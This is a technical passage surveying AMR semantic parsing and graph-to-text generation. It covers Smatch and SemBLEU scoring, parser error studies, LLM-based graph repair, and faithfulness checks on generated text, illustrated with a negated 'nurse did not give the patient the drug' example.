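The tests of newer models are limited evidence of how well language models can parse text into AMR. Qwen3-32B's score of 0.12 is close to the 0.14 that GPT-3.5 scored without examples on an earlier release of the corpus, and probably reflects the lack of examples as much as the model. Qwen3-32B and Ministral-14B are also small compared with the leading models of late 2026, and GPT-4o dates from 2024. A leading model given the annotation guidelines and the PropBank entries might do far better, but none of these experiments tried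 that.

The Llama results show that the gap comes from training. A model with one billion parameters, far weaker than GPT-4o at almost everything else, reached a Smatch score of 0.796 after two passes through the gold graphs. Barta and colleagues then rewarded it equally for four things: a valid graph, roles that PropBank allows for each verb sense, correctly numbered items under "and" and "or", and a high Smatch score. The share of verb frames with permitted roles rose from 96.5% to 99.2%, and Smatch rose to 0.819. On sentences from *The Little Prince*, though, the model gained almost nothing and still scored below SPRING, with 0.783 against 0.811.

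### Legal graphs with wrong meanings

In that test, 99.4% of SPRING's verb frames already followed PropBank's rules. Nearly all of its remaining errors are therefore in graphs that follow those rules, so a rule checker would miss them. For example, it would accept the nurse graph with the nurse and patient swapped, because give-01 allows a patient as its giver.

To find such errors, Opitz and Frank had an experienced annotator compare graphs with their sentences. Two strong parsers, one based on BART and one on T5, produced the graphs from 200 sentences in AMR 3.0 and 200 in *The Little Prince*. The annotator accepted a graph if it fitted the sentence or departed from it only very slightly. On AMR 3.0, 62% of each parser's graphs passed. On *The Little Prince*, 58% of the BART parser's graphs passed and 69% of the T5 parser's. These rates probably understate the parsers' accuracy on ordinary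 text, because the researchers chose sentences on which the two parsers disagreed. The rates also depend on the judgment of only one annotator.

Two examples show that a graph that gets the meaning wrong can outscore an acceptable one. In the first, the narrator of *The Little Prince* is amazed at being woken by an odd little voice. The parser left out the waking and made the voice itself the cause of the amazement, but the graph still scored 0.88. In the second, "Looking over to the flag", both parsers used the ordinary verb sense for looking, while the gold graph used a rarer one that means examining something idly. The annotator accepted both parsers' graphs, which arguably give the more natural reading, but they scored 0.2.

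*AMR Parsing is Far from Solved* (Groschwitz, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) introduces GrAPES, a test suite that shows which constructions parsers get wrong. It has 36 categories and 19,590 test points. Most of them come from the AMR 3.0 test set, and the rest were taken from existing corpora, generated from grammars or written by hand. Each test checks only the part of the graph that matters for its category. For "The mechanic ran across the room to the centrifuge and turned it off", one test checks whether an edge with the right label connects the node for "ran" to the node for "centrifuge". A graph with only that edge wrong fails the test but has a Smatch score of 0.92.

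Some of AMRBart's results, in percent:

| What the parser has to get right | Example | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Names that occur in the training data | | 94 |
| Common verb senses | "He used the tool" | 86 |
| Names that do not occur there | "Capitol Hill" | 76 |
| What a prepositional phrase belongs to | "Sophie knew the journalist with the telescope" | 66 |
| Clauses nested inside clauses, whole graph correct | "The lawyer said that you knew that …" | 63 |
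| Concepts that do not occur in the training data | "gown" | 45 |
| Pronouns that need context | "Obama's VP said the president forgot his coat" | 39 |
| Verb senses that do not occur in the training data | "a dry sense of humor" | 0 |

A parser can fail one of these tests without making the error the test is meant to detect. If it misnames the centrifuge, for example, the graph has no centrifuge node for the edge to reach. Groschwitz and colleagues therefore count separately how often the nodes a test needs are present. For prepositional phrases, AMRBart had them in 95% of cases, so most of its failures were attachment errors. For pronouns, it had them in only 61% of cases, and it still got about a third of those wrong. The pronoun category has only 36 items, so the parser's true success rate on pronouns could be anywhere from about 25% to 55%.

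Two further results from Groschwitz and colleagues bear on the hospital example. AMRBart's F1 for negation, which they calculated with an older set of measures, was 0.73, well below its overall 0.84. They also noticed that, in the generated sentences that included pronouns, parsers resolved male pronouns correctly more often than female ones, which matters to an inspector using the graph to find out who "she" was. None of the text tested was medical, and Yuen and colleagues warn that parsers may do worse on medical text.

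### Longer paths

SemBLEU, the main alternative to Smatch, borrows its method from BLEU. Instead of single triples it compares paths through the graph, by default paths of one, two and three nodes with the edges between them. The nurse graph is too shallow to have a path of three nodes, so put it inside a longer sentence, "The doctor said that the nurse did not give the patient the drug":

```
(s / say-01
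   :ARG0 (d2 / doctor)
   :ARG1 (g / give-01
            :polarity -
            :ARG0 (n / nurse)
            :ARG1 (d / drug)
            :ARG2 (p / patient)))
```

This graph has 12 triples, not counting the root. It has seven nodes, if the minus sign counts as one, and six two-node paths. It also has four three-node paths, which all run from the "saying" node through the "giving" node. The last three columns below show the share of paths in a faulty graph that also occur in the gold graph.

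| Error | Smatch | One node | Two nodes | Three nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation missing | 0.96 | 6 of 6 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 |
| Wrong concept for the giving | 0.92 | 6 of 7 | 1 of 6 | 0 of 4 |
| Nurse and patient swapped | 0.83 | 7 of 7 | 4 of 6 | 2 of 4 |

SemBLEU takes the geometric mean of the three shares, so a very low share at one length lowers the whole score sharply. A wrong concept for the giving affects one triple in twelve under Smatch, but it is by far the worst of the three errors under SemBLEU because it breaks every path through that node.

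SemBLEU also penalizes a missing negation only slightly. Everything left in the graph is correct, so all three shares are perfect, and the score drops only because SemBLEU, like BLEU, penalizes output that is too short. Longer paths add weight mainly to nodes in the middle of the graph, while the minus sign is at the edge with nothing beneath it. Anyone concerned about lost negations should count them separately, whichever score they use.

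It is also unclear whether SemBLEU follows human judgement better than other scores do. In Opitz and Frank's study, it agreed with the annotator about which of two graphs was better in 63% to 74% of cases, much like the other scores. On AMR 3.0, it was the only established graph score that did no better than chance at separating acceptable from unacceptable graphs. The sample was small, and the study doesn't establish which score is best. Almost every score ranked the parsers correctly when the comparison included a much older and weaker parser, so the difficulty is mainly in ranking good parsers.

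### Asking a language model to repair the graph

General models may be useful for noticing errors in an AMR graph even if they are poor at writing one from scratch. Yuen and colleagues built a repair pipeline on this idea. AMRBart parses a sentence into a graph, then turns the graph back into text. GPT-4o breaks both the original sentence and the regenerated one into small statements about details such as events, participants, negation and quantities, and compares them one by one. For each difference, it decides whether the graph is wrong or the generator just phrased the text badly. It can then make at most two repairs, and only with a confidence of 0.70 or more. Its prompt states that the graph is probably right and that the default is to change nothing. Ordinary software then checks that the result is still a valid graph.

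AMRBart parsed "The teacher asked the student to leave" as if the teacher were the one leaving. Moving one edge from the teacher to the student was enough to correct the graph. In a sentence about China being concerned at the situation in Iraq, the parser reversed the two roles, making the situation concerned about China.

A fuller version of the pipeline also gives GPT-4o the output of conventional language tools, such as part-of-speech tags, grammatical dependencies and a separate analysis of semantic roles. It made repairs in 456 of 1,471 GrAPES sentences (31%) and 113 of 1,898 in AMR 3.0 (6%). The SemBLEU scores were:

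| Test sentences | AMRBart alone | Basic repair | Repair with language tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of GrAPES | 0.671 | 0.695 | 0.706 |
| GrAPES sentences repaired in all three runs | 0.639 | 0.746 | 0.780 |
| All of AMR 3.0 | 0.721 | 0.724 | 0.728 |
| AMR 3.0 sentences repaired in all three runs | 0.699 | 0.719 | 0.735 |

The gains in the second row are large. GPT-4o never received the gold graphs, so these gains show that it often found real errors. A manual check of one run put its accuracy at 91%. Ordinary text left much less room for improvement, and Smatch on AMR 3.0 rose only from 0.842 to 0.845.

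In Yuen and colleagues' data, repairs raised SemBLEU about twice as much as Smatch, but their conclusion that SemBLEU is more sensitive to meaning needs more support. A score can change more in response to the same edit simply because it counts the edited node several times, as in the table of paths above. Showing that SemBLEU measures meaning better would require comparing it with human judgements of the repaired graphs, and Opitz and Frank's results give little reason to expect it to do clearly better.

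The pipeline can also miss parsing errors because it looks for them mainly by comparing the original sentence with one regenerated from the graph. If the graph wrongly had the patient giving the drug to the nurse, a generator that favors plausible sentences might well switch the roles back, and the comparison would find nothing. The prompt lets GPT-4o act on a defect in the graph alone, but it makes the regenerated text the main evidence. The pipeline may miss negation errors too. Only about 3.5% of the repaired AMR 3.0 sentences, roughly four, had a negation or contrast problem as their first repair. AMRBart has an F1 of 0.73 for negation, so it probably made more such errors than that.

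Stronger models didn't help. GPT-5.2 and o3, which reason more before answering, tended to make needless repairs, while the smaller GPT-4o-mini missed necessary ones. The team developed its prompt around GPT-4o and reports that it worked less well with Claude, Gemini and Grok, so the needless repairs may be due as much to the prompt as to the reasoning models. A plain request to repair the graph gave unstable results even with GPT-4o. The full process takes about 15 seconds and costs less than five cents per sentence, while a human annotator needs about ten minutes to write a graph.

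### Ten sentences at once

An inspector rarely wants the graph of one sentence. If a model's answer has ten sentences and each graph has a 6% chance of containing a serious error, the chance that all ten are sound is

0.94¹⁰ ≈ 0.54

So nearly half of such answers would include at least one bad graph. This calculation assumes that errors are independent, which they probably aren't. The parser may make an error in every sentence of an answer that keeps using an unfamiliar drug name, while it may make none in a simply worded answer. If errors cluster, more answers have no bad graphs and the rest contain several errors each. Without any assumption about how the errors relate, the chance of ten sound graphs could be anywhere from 0.40 to 0.94. The average number of bad graphs per answer is 0.6 in every case.

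The 6% is a proxy for the error rate. It is the share of AMR 3.0 sentences that the pipeline repaired, but a cautious pipeline misses errors, and some of its repairs are unnecessary. GrAPES measured one type of error and found that when AMRBart identifies a common verb correctly, it picks the wrong sense about one time in ten. The test set has about one such choice per sentence. If these errors are also independent, only about 35% of ten-sentence answers would have every one of these senses right, though not every wrong sense matters to the reader. For all ten graphs to be free of serious errors 95% of the time, a parser could make serious errors in only about 0.5% of graphs, or one in 200.

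### Do the parser's other candidates give a warning?

These rates would be less of a problem if bad graphs were flagged, so that a person could check those and trust the rest. With sequence-to-sequence parsers, an obvious candidate for a warning sign is disagreement among the parser's own outputs. These parsers usually work by beam search, which keeps the k most probable partial strings at each step and so ends with k complete graphs instead of one. If all k are nearly the same, the parser's confidence seems high, and the top graph looks safer to trust than if they differ widely.

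Kumar and colleagues tested this with six parsers and with 3, 5, 8 and 10 candidates per sentence. They measured how similar the candidates were to one another, turned the similarities into an uncertainty score in several ways, and asked whether high uncertainty went with low quality. Their yardstick is the Prediction Rejection Ratio. Sort the sentences by uncertainty, throw out the most uncertain share α, and let Q(α) be the average quality of the remaining graphs. If the warning works, Q rises as α grows. The area A under this curve sums up the improvement over all values of α, and the ratio places it between two reference points:

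PRR = (A_uncertainty − A_random) / (A_oracle − A_random)

The oracle, which always discards the worst graphs first, scores 1, and discarding graphs at random scores 0. A negative score means that following the warning discards better graphs than random selection would.

SPRING had the best average, 0.265. As a rough illustration, suppose the average quality is 0.85 and discarding the fifth of the graphs that are actually worst would raise it to 0.90. A warning that closed 26.5% of that gap would raise it to about 0.863. Such a warning could help a person decide which graphs to read first, but it isn't good enough to justify leaving the others unread.

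Asking for more candidates generally made the warning less reliable. For one parser based on T5, the average fell below zero at ten candidates. A longer list includes less probable variants, whose differences may have little to do with whether the top graph is right. The transition-based IBM parser was the steadiest as the number of candidates grew. Sentences of nine tokens or fewer, about the length of the nurse sentence, got the highest uncertainty scores, and the scores were least reliable for them.

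Kumar and colleagues judged quality with SemBLEU and two relatives of Smatch, so even a perfect ratio would mean only that the warning identifies graphs with low scores. A nurse graph without its minus sign has a high score, so an oracle based on these metrics would keep it. A parser can also make the same mistake in all of its candidates, which then agree and trigger no warning.

A program can check for lost negations much more simply, by flagging sentences that contain "not", "never", "no" or a similar word but whose graphs have no polarity edge. This check will raise some false alarms and will miss a minus sign attached to the wrong event. No particular word signals swapped roles, so finding them takes a person or a second parser built on a different principle, which may make its mistakes in different places.

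## Generating text from a graph and testing its faithfulness

An inspector who approves a content plan doesn't know what the generator will write from it. If the plan negates a statement with a minus sign and the generator leaves out the "not", the summary will mean the opposite of what the inspector approved. Such errors are easy to overlook because generators now write fluent English most of the time, and the usual score for generated text barely reflects them.

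### From graph to sentence

Most current generators work like a sequence-to-sequence parser in reverse. They take a linearized graph as input and produce the sentence one token at a time.

In *On the (In)effectiveness of AMR Augmentation for Large Language Models* (2026), Nguyen, Staiano and Sullivan trained two general-purpose models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, to generate sentences from AMR graphs. Each training example had a one-line instruction to generate a sentence, a graph from AMR 3.0, and the sentence the annotator had started from. They used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. The models have no rule for turning a polarity edge into "not" and have to learn this from the examples.

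Writing the graph as a line of text can put a role far from the event it belongs to. Early systems lost more than that. According to Mansouri, JAMR, the first generator for present-day AMR, began by removing re-entrancies to get a tree, so a graph for "The nurse wants to leave" would lose the edge that shows who leaves. Kamel, Guerranti and colleagues (2025), in *SAFT*, kept the line of text but added information about each token's place in the graph. They made every role a node of its own, merged repeated mentions of a variable, and calculated position codes from the eigenvectors of a matrix called the magnetic Laplacian:

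L = D − A ⊙ exp(iΘ), where Θᵤᵥ = 2πq(aᵤᵥ − aᵥᵤ)

A has a 1 wherever an arrow joins two nodes in either direction, D gives the number of neighbours of each node, and ⊙ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication. aᵤᵥ is 1 if an arrow runs from u to v, and q is a constant. Reversing an arrow flips the sign of the angle Θ, so the codes preserve direction, which an ordinary Laplacian ignores.

Whatever the design, the generator has to supply tense, articles, number and word order. All of these sentences express the nurse graph correctly:

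- The nurse did not give the patient the drug.
- The nurse will not give the patient the drug.
- Nurses do not give patients drugs.
- The drug was not given to the patient by the nurse.

AMR does not record tense or aspect, so the same graph can produce sentences that a hospital could read as a missed dose, a plan to withhold treatment, or a general policy. A generator that writes the sentence about a plan follows its graph but may still misreport the patient's chart. Uniform Meaning Representation, a successor to AMR, records tense and aspect, and *Generating Text from Uniform Meaning Representation* (2025) describes how to adapt AMR generators to it.

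### Why BLEU is a poor judge

Researchers usually score a generator by comparing its output with the one sentence from which the annotator made the graph. BLEU, the most common measure, counts shared sequences of one to four words:

BLEU = B · (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4)

Here pₙ is the share of the output's n-word sequences that also occur in the reference sentence. B penalises short outputs. It is 1 if the output is at least as long as the reference, and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise, where r is the number of words in the reference and c is the number in the output.

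Take "The nurse did not give the patient the drug" as the reference. The output "The nurse did give the patient the drug" has shares of 8/8, 6/7, 4/6 and 2/5, and B is 0.88, so it scores 0.61, or 61 on the 0-to-100 scale that most papers use. Ignoring capitals and full stops, the same calculation gives:

| Output | Fits the graph? | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| The nurse will not give the patient the drug | yes | 66 |
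| The nurse did give the patient the drug | no, negation lost | 61 |
| The patient did not give the nurse the drug | no, roles swapped | 43 |
| The nurse gave the patient the drug | no, negation lost | 37 |
| The drug was not given to the patient by the nurse | yes | 0 |

The passive sentence scores zero because it shares no three-word sequence with the reference. Software often replaces such zeros with small values, but one common method would raise the score only to about 13. *Towards a Decomposable Metric for Explainable Evaluation of Text Generation from AMR* (Opitz and Frank, 2020) gives a similar example, using a graph about a cat that may be playing. "Perhaps, the cat plays the flute" scores 54, while the accurate "Maybe the cat is playing" scores 18.

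Published scores pool the counts over a whole test set, which reduces the effect of some of these accidents. The following BLEU scores are for AMR 3.0. Kamel and colleagues took the scores for SPRING and BiBL, another model that both parses and generates, from the developers' papers.

| Generator | BLEU |
|---|---|
| SPRING | 44.9 |
| BiBL | 47.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned by Nguyen and colleagues | 45.7 |
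| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned by Nguyen and colleagues | 46.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, fine-tuned by Kamel and colleagues | 53.5 |
| The same Llama 3.2 3B with graph positions | 54.2 |

Nguyen and colleagues call their generators competitive with the best earlier ones, which is fair if BiBL is the standard. It is odd that a 3-billion-parameter Llama model beat an 8-billion-parameter one by more than seven points. The two teams wrote the graphs out in different orders and may have treated capitals and punctuation differently. Such differences in preparation can change scores by several points. StructAdapt scored 48.0 on AMR 3.0 in its developers' tests but 42.7 in *GPT4AMR* (Ji and Wein, 2025).

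Adding codes for graph positions raised BLEU by 0.8 on average over six models, and by 1.1 to 4.4 on graphs at least eight levels deep. The larger gains on deep graphs would be consistent with the codes helping the model track distant relations. But Kamel and colleagues used only BLEU and chrF++, which both measure overlap with the reference, so their results don't show that the sentences became more faithful.

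Nguyen and colleagues also found that further training can make a generator worse. After they trained the same two models on other language tasks, with graphs as an additional input, the BLEU scores for generation dropped to 43.9 and 43.1.

### Asking people

People can judge a sentence against the graph without a reference sentence. For *A Human Evaluation of AMR-to-English Generation Systems*, Manning, Wein and Schneider (2020) recruited nine annotators with AMR training to judge five generators on 100 graphs. Annotators first rated each sentence's fluency on a slider, without seeing the graph. They then saw the graph and rated adequacy, or how accurately the sentence expressed it. They also ticked boxes if they couldn't understand the sentence or if it left out or added information. The researchers mixed in the human-written originals without labelling them.

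The systems below are all older than the fine-tuned models above, so their scores are historical. Four were neural networks, and the last used handwritten rules. The systems are listed under their lead developers' names.

| Generator | Fluency | Adequacy | Incomprehensible | Information missing | Information added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Konstas | 78 | 81 | 10% | 35% | 12% |
| Zhu | 72 | 74 | 16% | 36% | 26% |
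| Ribeiro | 67 | 64 | 20% | 47% | 32% |
| Guo | 62 | 69 | 22% | 41% | 22% |
| Manning (rules) | 37 | 54 | 58% | 18% | 9% |
| Human-written original | 88 | 94 | 5% | 5% | 10% |

The rule-based generator left out and added the least information, but its sentences were often broken. From a graph for thanking someone for reading, it wrote "Thank you read." Its true rate of additions may be a little higher than measured, since invented details are hard to spot in a sentence that makes no sense. Ribeiro's system was more fluent but less faithful. From a graph about a Russian laboratory that stored anthrax and plague, it wrote about "anthrax, prostitution" and other deadly bacteria.

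Annotators ticked the "information added" box for 10% of the human originals, which shows that this category is noisy. At least one annotator counted some uses of tense as additions. Average agreement between annotators on this box, corrected for chance, was only 0.35, where 1 is perfect. The boxes also don't show how serious an error is, since a lost "not" and a lost adjective both count as missing information.

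Manning and colleagues used these ratings to test the automatic scores. BLEU's ranking of the five systems broadly matched the ratings. For single sentences, its correlation with adequacy was 0.52, compared with 0.60 for BERTScore, which compares words using numerical representations of their meaning in context. So BLEU can help a developer choose between generators, but it isn't reliable enough for an inspector to decide whether a single summary is safe to release.

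### Parsing the output back

The round-trip test replaces the human reader with a parser. The generator g writes a sentence from graph G, a parser P turns the sentence back into a graph, and a graph score S compares the two:

round-trip score = S(G, P(g(G)))

It needs no reference sentence, and active and passive versions can both get full marks. Opitz and Frank used S²match, a variant of Smatch that gives partial credit for similar concepts. The test's weakness is that both the generator and the parser can make mistakes. Suppose the plan is the nurse graph:

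| Generator writes | Parser | Returned graph | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The nurse gave the patient the drug" | reads it correctly | no minus sign | real error found |
| "The nurse did not give the patient the drug" | drops the minus sign | no minus sign | false alarm |
| "The nurse gave the patient the drug" | adds a minus sign | same as the plan | error hidden |

The returned graphs in the first two rows are identical, so any graph score will be the same for both. Their Smatch score is 0.93, the same as for any nurse graph without its minus sign, so a program has to compare the polarity edges separately to detect the missing sign.

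The third row is unlikely here because nothing in the sentence suggests a negation. Errors can cancel out more easily when the text contains a "not". Suppose the plan is that the doctor told the nurse not to give the patient the drug, but the generator writes "The doctor did not tell the nurse to give the patient the drug." If the parser wrongly attaches the minus sign to the giving, its graph matches the plan and the sentence passes, even though it no longer reports that the doctor forbade anything.

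Opitz and Frank's results show how common false alarms can be. When they parsed the human-written originals, where the generator cannot be at fault, the overall score was only 81.5 out of 100, and the parser recovered only 70.5% of the negations. If a generator drops 5% of negations, it will drop 50 in 1,000 sentences whose plans each have one. The parser will miss 29.5% of the other 950, or about 280. The test will therefore report 330 lost negations, of which only about 15% are the generator's errors. This estimate ignores minus signs that the parser adds by mistake. A newer parser should do better, although AMRBart's F1 of 0.73 for negation suggests that the problem remains.

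The test does find real reversals. In one of Opitz and Frank's examples, the graph meant that "we" were responsible and not afraid. A fine-tuned version of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, wrote a sentence in which we were not responsible and were afraid. The parser parsed it correctly, and the F1 for negation was zero. Another generator's sentence had the negation right and got a perfect score.

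Parser errors matter less when comparing whole systems because they affect every system. When Opitz and Frank repeated the test with two other parsers, the scores moved by several points, but the ranking of the seven generators hardly changed. But a low score for a single sentence is only a reason to look at that sentence. The word search that catches a parser's lost minus signs can also flag any sentence that has no negative word or prefix although its plan has a minus sign.

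### Comparing sentences by entailment

An entailment model takes two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and puts the pair into one of three classes. The hypothesis may follow from the premise (entailment), conflict with it (contradiction), or be possible but not guaranteed (neutral). To test a generator, a program can compare its output with the original sentence in both directions:

| Output, where the original is "The nurse did not give the patient the drug" | Does the output follow from the original? | Does the original follow from the output? |
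|---|---|---|
| The drug was not given to the patient by the nurse | yes | yes |
| The nurse gave the patient the drug | contradiction | contradiction |
| The busy nurse did not give the patient the drug | neutral | yes |
| The patient did not get the drug from anyone | neutral | yes |

Entailment has to be checked in both directions, because the output with the invented "busy" still implies the original, and an output that leaves something out still follows from the original.

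This avoids the parser, and a lost negation becomes a contradiction instead of one missing triple. But the method needs a sentence to compare the output with. If a person wrote the plan from scratch, someone would have to write that sentence or generate it from a simple template. The method can also penalise output that fits the graph. For example, "did not give" and "will not give" both fit the same graph, but neither follows from the other.

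Entailment models make mistakes too. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, 8-billion-parameter models fine-tuned on a standard entailment dataset without any graphs had F1 values of about 91 to 92 out of 100. People wrote the sentence pairs in that dataset, so these values may overstate performance on the odd phrasing that generators sometimes produce. An entailment model and a parser are likely to make different mistakes, so a sentence that passes both tests is more likely to be faithful than one that passes either alone.

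### Fluent or obedient

A generator that follows learned habits of English writes smoothly but may replace an unusual plan with a more usual sentence. One that sticks closely to the graph may be awkward. Opitz and Frank measured both sides. Their meaning score is the round-trip score, and their form score is the percentage of outputs that GPT-2 considers about as natural as the human original or better. These are the results for the three generators with the best form scores:

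| Generator | Meaning | F1 for negation | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph-based network trained to keep the graph recoverable | 75.3 | 65.0 | 55.7 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-2, large | 74.5 | 62.3 | 69.8 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-2, medium | 73.7 | 55.3 | 74.0 |
| Human-written original | 81.5 | 78.5 | 100 |

The medium GPT-2 model scores only 1.6 points lower on overall meaning and 18 points higher on form, but its loss on negation is larger. Of the seven generators tested, it had the best form score and the worst negation score. It also produced the sentence that reversed who was responsible.

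GPT-2's scores might be biased towards text from related models, but a native speaker who compared 50 pairs of sentences agreed with its rankings in 42. The meaning scores may also be biased, because the graph-based network's training rewarded something close to what the round trip measures.

Opitz and Frank combine meaning M and form F into a single score:

MF = (1 + β²) · M · F / (β² · M + F)

A smaller β gives more weight to meaning. At β = 0.5, where meaning counts twice as much as form, the medium GPT-2 model still scores higher than the graph-based network, 73.8 to 70.3. The graph-based network overtakes it only when β drops below about 0.25, where meaning counts roughly four times as much as form. Someone mainly worried about lost negations would do better to look at the negation column than to adjust β.

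A better generator can improve both fluency and adequacy, so the trade-off between them is not inevitable. In Manning and colleagues' evaluation, the Konstas system came first in both, and the two ratings generally rose together.

A language model can also polish a draft written by a generator that follows the graph closely. Ji and Wein tried this with four generators, three language models and a range of prompts. Four native English speakers then rated 20 of AMRBart's sentences and the language models' paraphrases of them on a scale from 1 to 4. The adequacy ratings measured agreement with the human-written original, not with the graph.

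| Version | Fluency | Adequacy |
|---|---|---|
| AMRBart's own sentence | 3.48 | 3.16 |
| Paraphrase by GPT-4o mini | 3.76 | 3.18 |
| Paraphrase by GPT-4.1 | 3.38 | 3.21 |
| Paraphrase by Qwen3-14B | 3.45 | 3.04 |

GPT-4o mini clearly improved fluency with no measurable loss of adequacy. Its prompt told it to act as a copyeditor, restructure sentences and avoid synonyms. The prompts for the other two models also included worked examples and the graph, but their sentences were slightly less fluent than AMRBart's. BLEU did not reflect GPT-4o mini's improvement, falling from 48.2 to 32.6 with the same prompt on the full test set.

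When simply asked to paraphrase, GPT-4o mini substituted synonyms freely. In one draft from SPRING, it replaced a pledge to defend some islands "by death" with "with unwavering determination", which no longer mentions dying. The copyeditor prompt was meant to prevent such changes, but 20 sentences are too few to show that it does. Even if none of the 20 had reversed the meaning, the true rate of reversals could be as high as 14%.

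If the paraphrasing model receives only the draft, it can't restore anything the generator left out, and it can introduce errors of its own, so the faithfulness tests have to run on the polished text. Good results on these test sets also don't guarantee that a generator will accurately express a plan that a person has changed, because nearly all the graphs came from sentences people had written.

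## Controlling output by editing the graph

A person or program can change a sentence's meaning by editing its graph and generating a new sentence from the result. Retyping is quicker for a single sentence, but graph edits are more useful when a program must make the same kind of change in thousands of sentences, or when someone wants to approve the exact change in meaning before the system writes any text.

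The procedure has four steps: parse the sentence, apply a named edit to the graph, generate a new sentence, and verify it. Li, Michail and colleagues (2025), in *Sentence Smith*, write the first three steps as one formula:

s′ = g(tₙ(… t₁(p(s)) …))

The parser p turns the original sentence s into a graph, the edits t₁ to tₙ change the graph one after another, and the generator g writes the new sentence s′ from the result. One example starts with a sentence about a snake biting a tiger. Removing the tiger and then negating the biting produces a sentence about a harmless snake. People write the edit rules, while the parser and generator are ready-made models based on BART.

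Li and colleagues built the system to test embedding models, which convert texts into lists of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A hard test needs pairs of sentences that look alike but differ in meaning, so they designed all five edits to change the meaning. The program picks the nodes at random. For two of the edits, it looks up words in WordNet, a database that records which words are opposites and which are more general than others.

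| Edit | Change to the graph | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | attach a minus sign to a node | "you need to" becomes "you don't need to" |
| Role swap | exchange two nodes | a snake bites a tiger, then a tiger bites a snake |
| Deletion | remove a node that has nothing beneath it | "is not known" becomes "was known" |
| Antonym | replace a concept with its opposite | "near" becomes "far from" |
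| Hypernym | replace a concept with a more general one | "snake" becomes "animal" |

### Two edits on the nurse graph

Exchanging the nurse and the patient gives this graph:

```
(g / give-01
   :polarity -
   :ARG0 (p / patient)
   :ARG1 (d / drug)
   :ARG2 (n / nurse))
```

If the nurse and the patient are swapped, a faithful generator would write "The patient did not give the nurse the drug." But a rule that swaps any two nodes could just as easily swap the nurse and the drug, producing the nonsensical "The drug did not give the patient the nurse." *ALEE* (Michail, Psychias and colleagues, 2026), a successor to Sentence Smith, restricts the rule to ARG0 and ARG1. This suits verbs like "bite", but in the nurse graph it always swaps the nurse and the drug. To swap the nurse and the patient instead, an editor has to look up the roles of give-01 and specify ARG0 and ARG2.

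Deletion can remove any of four nodes from the original nurse graph:

| Node removed | Likely new sentence | Relation to the original |
|---|---|---|
| minus sign | The nurse gave the patient the drug | contradicts it |
| patient | The nurse did not give the drug | claims more |
| nurse | The patient was not given the drug | claims more |
| drug | The nurse did not give the patient anything | claims more |

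Removing a participant from the graph usually makes a sentence vaguer and therefore less likely to be false. If "The nurse gave the patient the drug" is true, then "The patient was given the drug" is also true. In a negated sentence, removing a participant makes the claim stronger. "The nurse did not give the patient the drug" would still be true if a doctor had given it, but "The patient was not given the drug" would be false. An editor who deletes the nurse's node to protect the nurse's privacy could therefore create an unsupported claim.

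Replacing a concept can also change the meaning of the edges attached to it. Suppose the antonym rule replaces "give" with "take". The rule keeps the old sense number, so give-01 becomes take-01, although PropBank numbers each verb's senses separately. In take-01, ARG2 is the source of the thing taken. The patient is still ARG2, so the graph now means that the nurse did not take the drug from the patient.

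### A filter that rejects good edits

In the final step, Li and colleagues use an entailment model to compare the new sentence with the original. Someone who wants paraphrases should discard contradictions and neutral pairs, while someone who wants a change in meaning should discard pairs that entail each other. For their test material, they kept only pairs that the model classified as contradictions with more than 90% confidence.

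In the nurse example, removing the minus sign produces a clear contradiction, so the pair passes the filter. The role swap should fail, because it can be true both that the nurse did not give the patient the drug and that the patient did not give it to the nurse. A perfect entailment model would label this pair neutral, and the filter would discard an edit that the system had carried out correctly.

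Li and colleagues show all five edits of "I'm happy that things are going so well". Only the negation and the antonym passed. Deleting "I" gave "Happy things are going so well", which the entailment model scored as 96% likely to follow from the original. The role swap exchanged "I" with "so", which doesn't really swap roles. Negations and antonyms make up about two thirds of the 13,193 pairs in the finished collection, and deletions and hypernyms together make up less than a fifth. The entailment model still accepted roughly 2,000 role swaps as contradictions, probably because it treats two similar sentences as descriptions of the same event.

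### What the human ratings measured

Two annotators each judged 200 of the finished pairs by comparing the edited sentence with the original. Half the pairs came from PAWS, a collection of closely worded paraphrases, and half from a collection of paraphrases by ChatGPT. Where the annotators' figures differed, the table gives both.

| Source of the sentences | Meaning differs | Fluency worse | Fluency the same | Fluency better |
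|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAWS | 98% and 99% | 34% and 41% | 30% and 33% | 36% and 26% |
| ChatGPT paraphrases | 100% and 99% | 42% and 45% | 35% and 37% | 23% and 18% |

Every pair in the sample had already passed the contradiction filter, so the ratings for meaning mainly confirm that the filter works. They don't measure how often the parser, edit and generator produce a usable sentence without the filter.

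The annotators also judged only whether the meaning differed, and any serious error by the parser or generator makes it differ. Nobody asked them whether the intended edit was the only change, which is the question that matters for control.

Some of the published examples fail that stricter test. An antonym edit of "Jean-Marc Wenger, who lives in Klingau, found the gold" correctly made Wenger lose the gold, but it also changed the town to Klanau. Another edit should only have removed a detail from a sentence about Willis, who visited the Neon Museum for "her 90th birthday", but it also changed "her" to "his" and the museum's name to "Neo Museum". Another antonym edit changed the name of the British minister David Willetts to "David Blankts". All of these are valid test pairs because the meanings differ, but an editor correcting a patient's record could not accept any of them.

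The tense can also change, because the graph does not record it. An edit that only removed the minus sign turned "The reason for the crash is not known" into "The reason for the crash was known".

### How many edits survive

Li and colleagues don't report how many candidates they generated before filtering. Michail and colleagues come closer to reporting a yield, since they applied all but deletion of the five edits to 1,012 English sentences and counted the results that passed an entailment filter.

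| Edit | Accepted results | Share of the 1,012 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 558 | 55% |
| Antonym | 484 | 48% |
| Role swap | 334 | 33% |
| Hypernym | 216 | 21% |

These shares depend on more than how well the parser and generator work. Some sentences contain no word with a listed opposite, and others have no event with both an ARG0 and an ARG1. The filter also discards any pair in which one sentence very probably follows from the other. Correct hypernym edits often produce such pairs, because if a penguin swam, a bird swam. Michail and colleagues acknowledge this conflict but kept the filter setting because it let through the fewest bad pairs. An operator who needs a specific edit to a specific sentence should expect the system to return nothing quite often.

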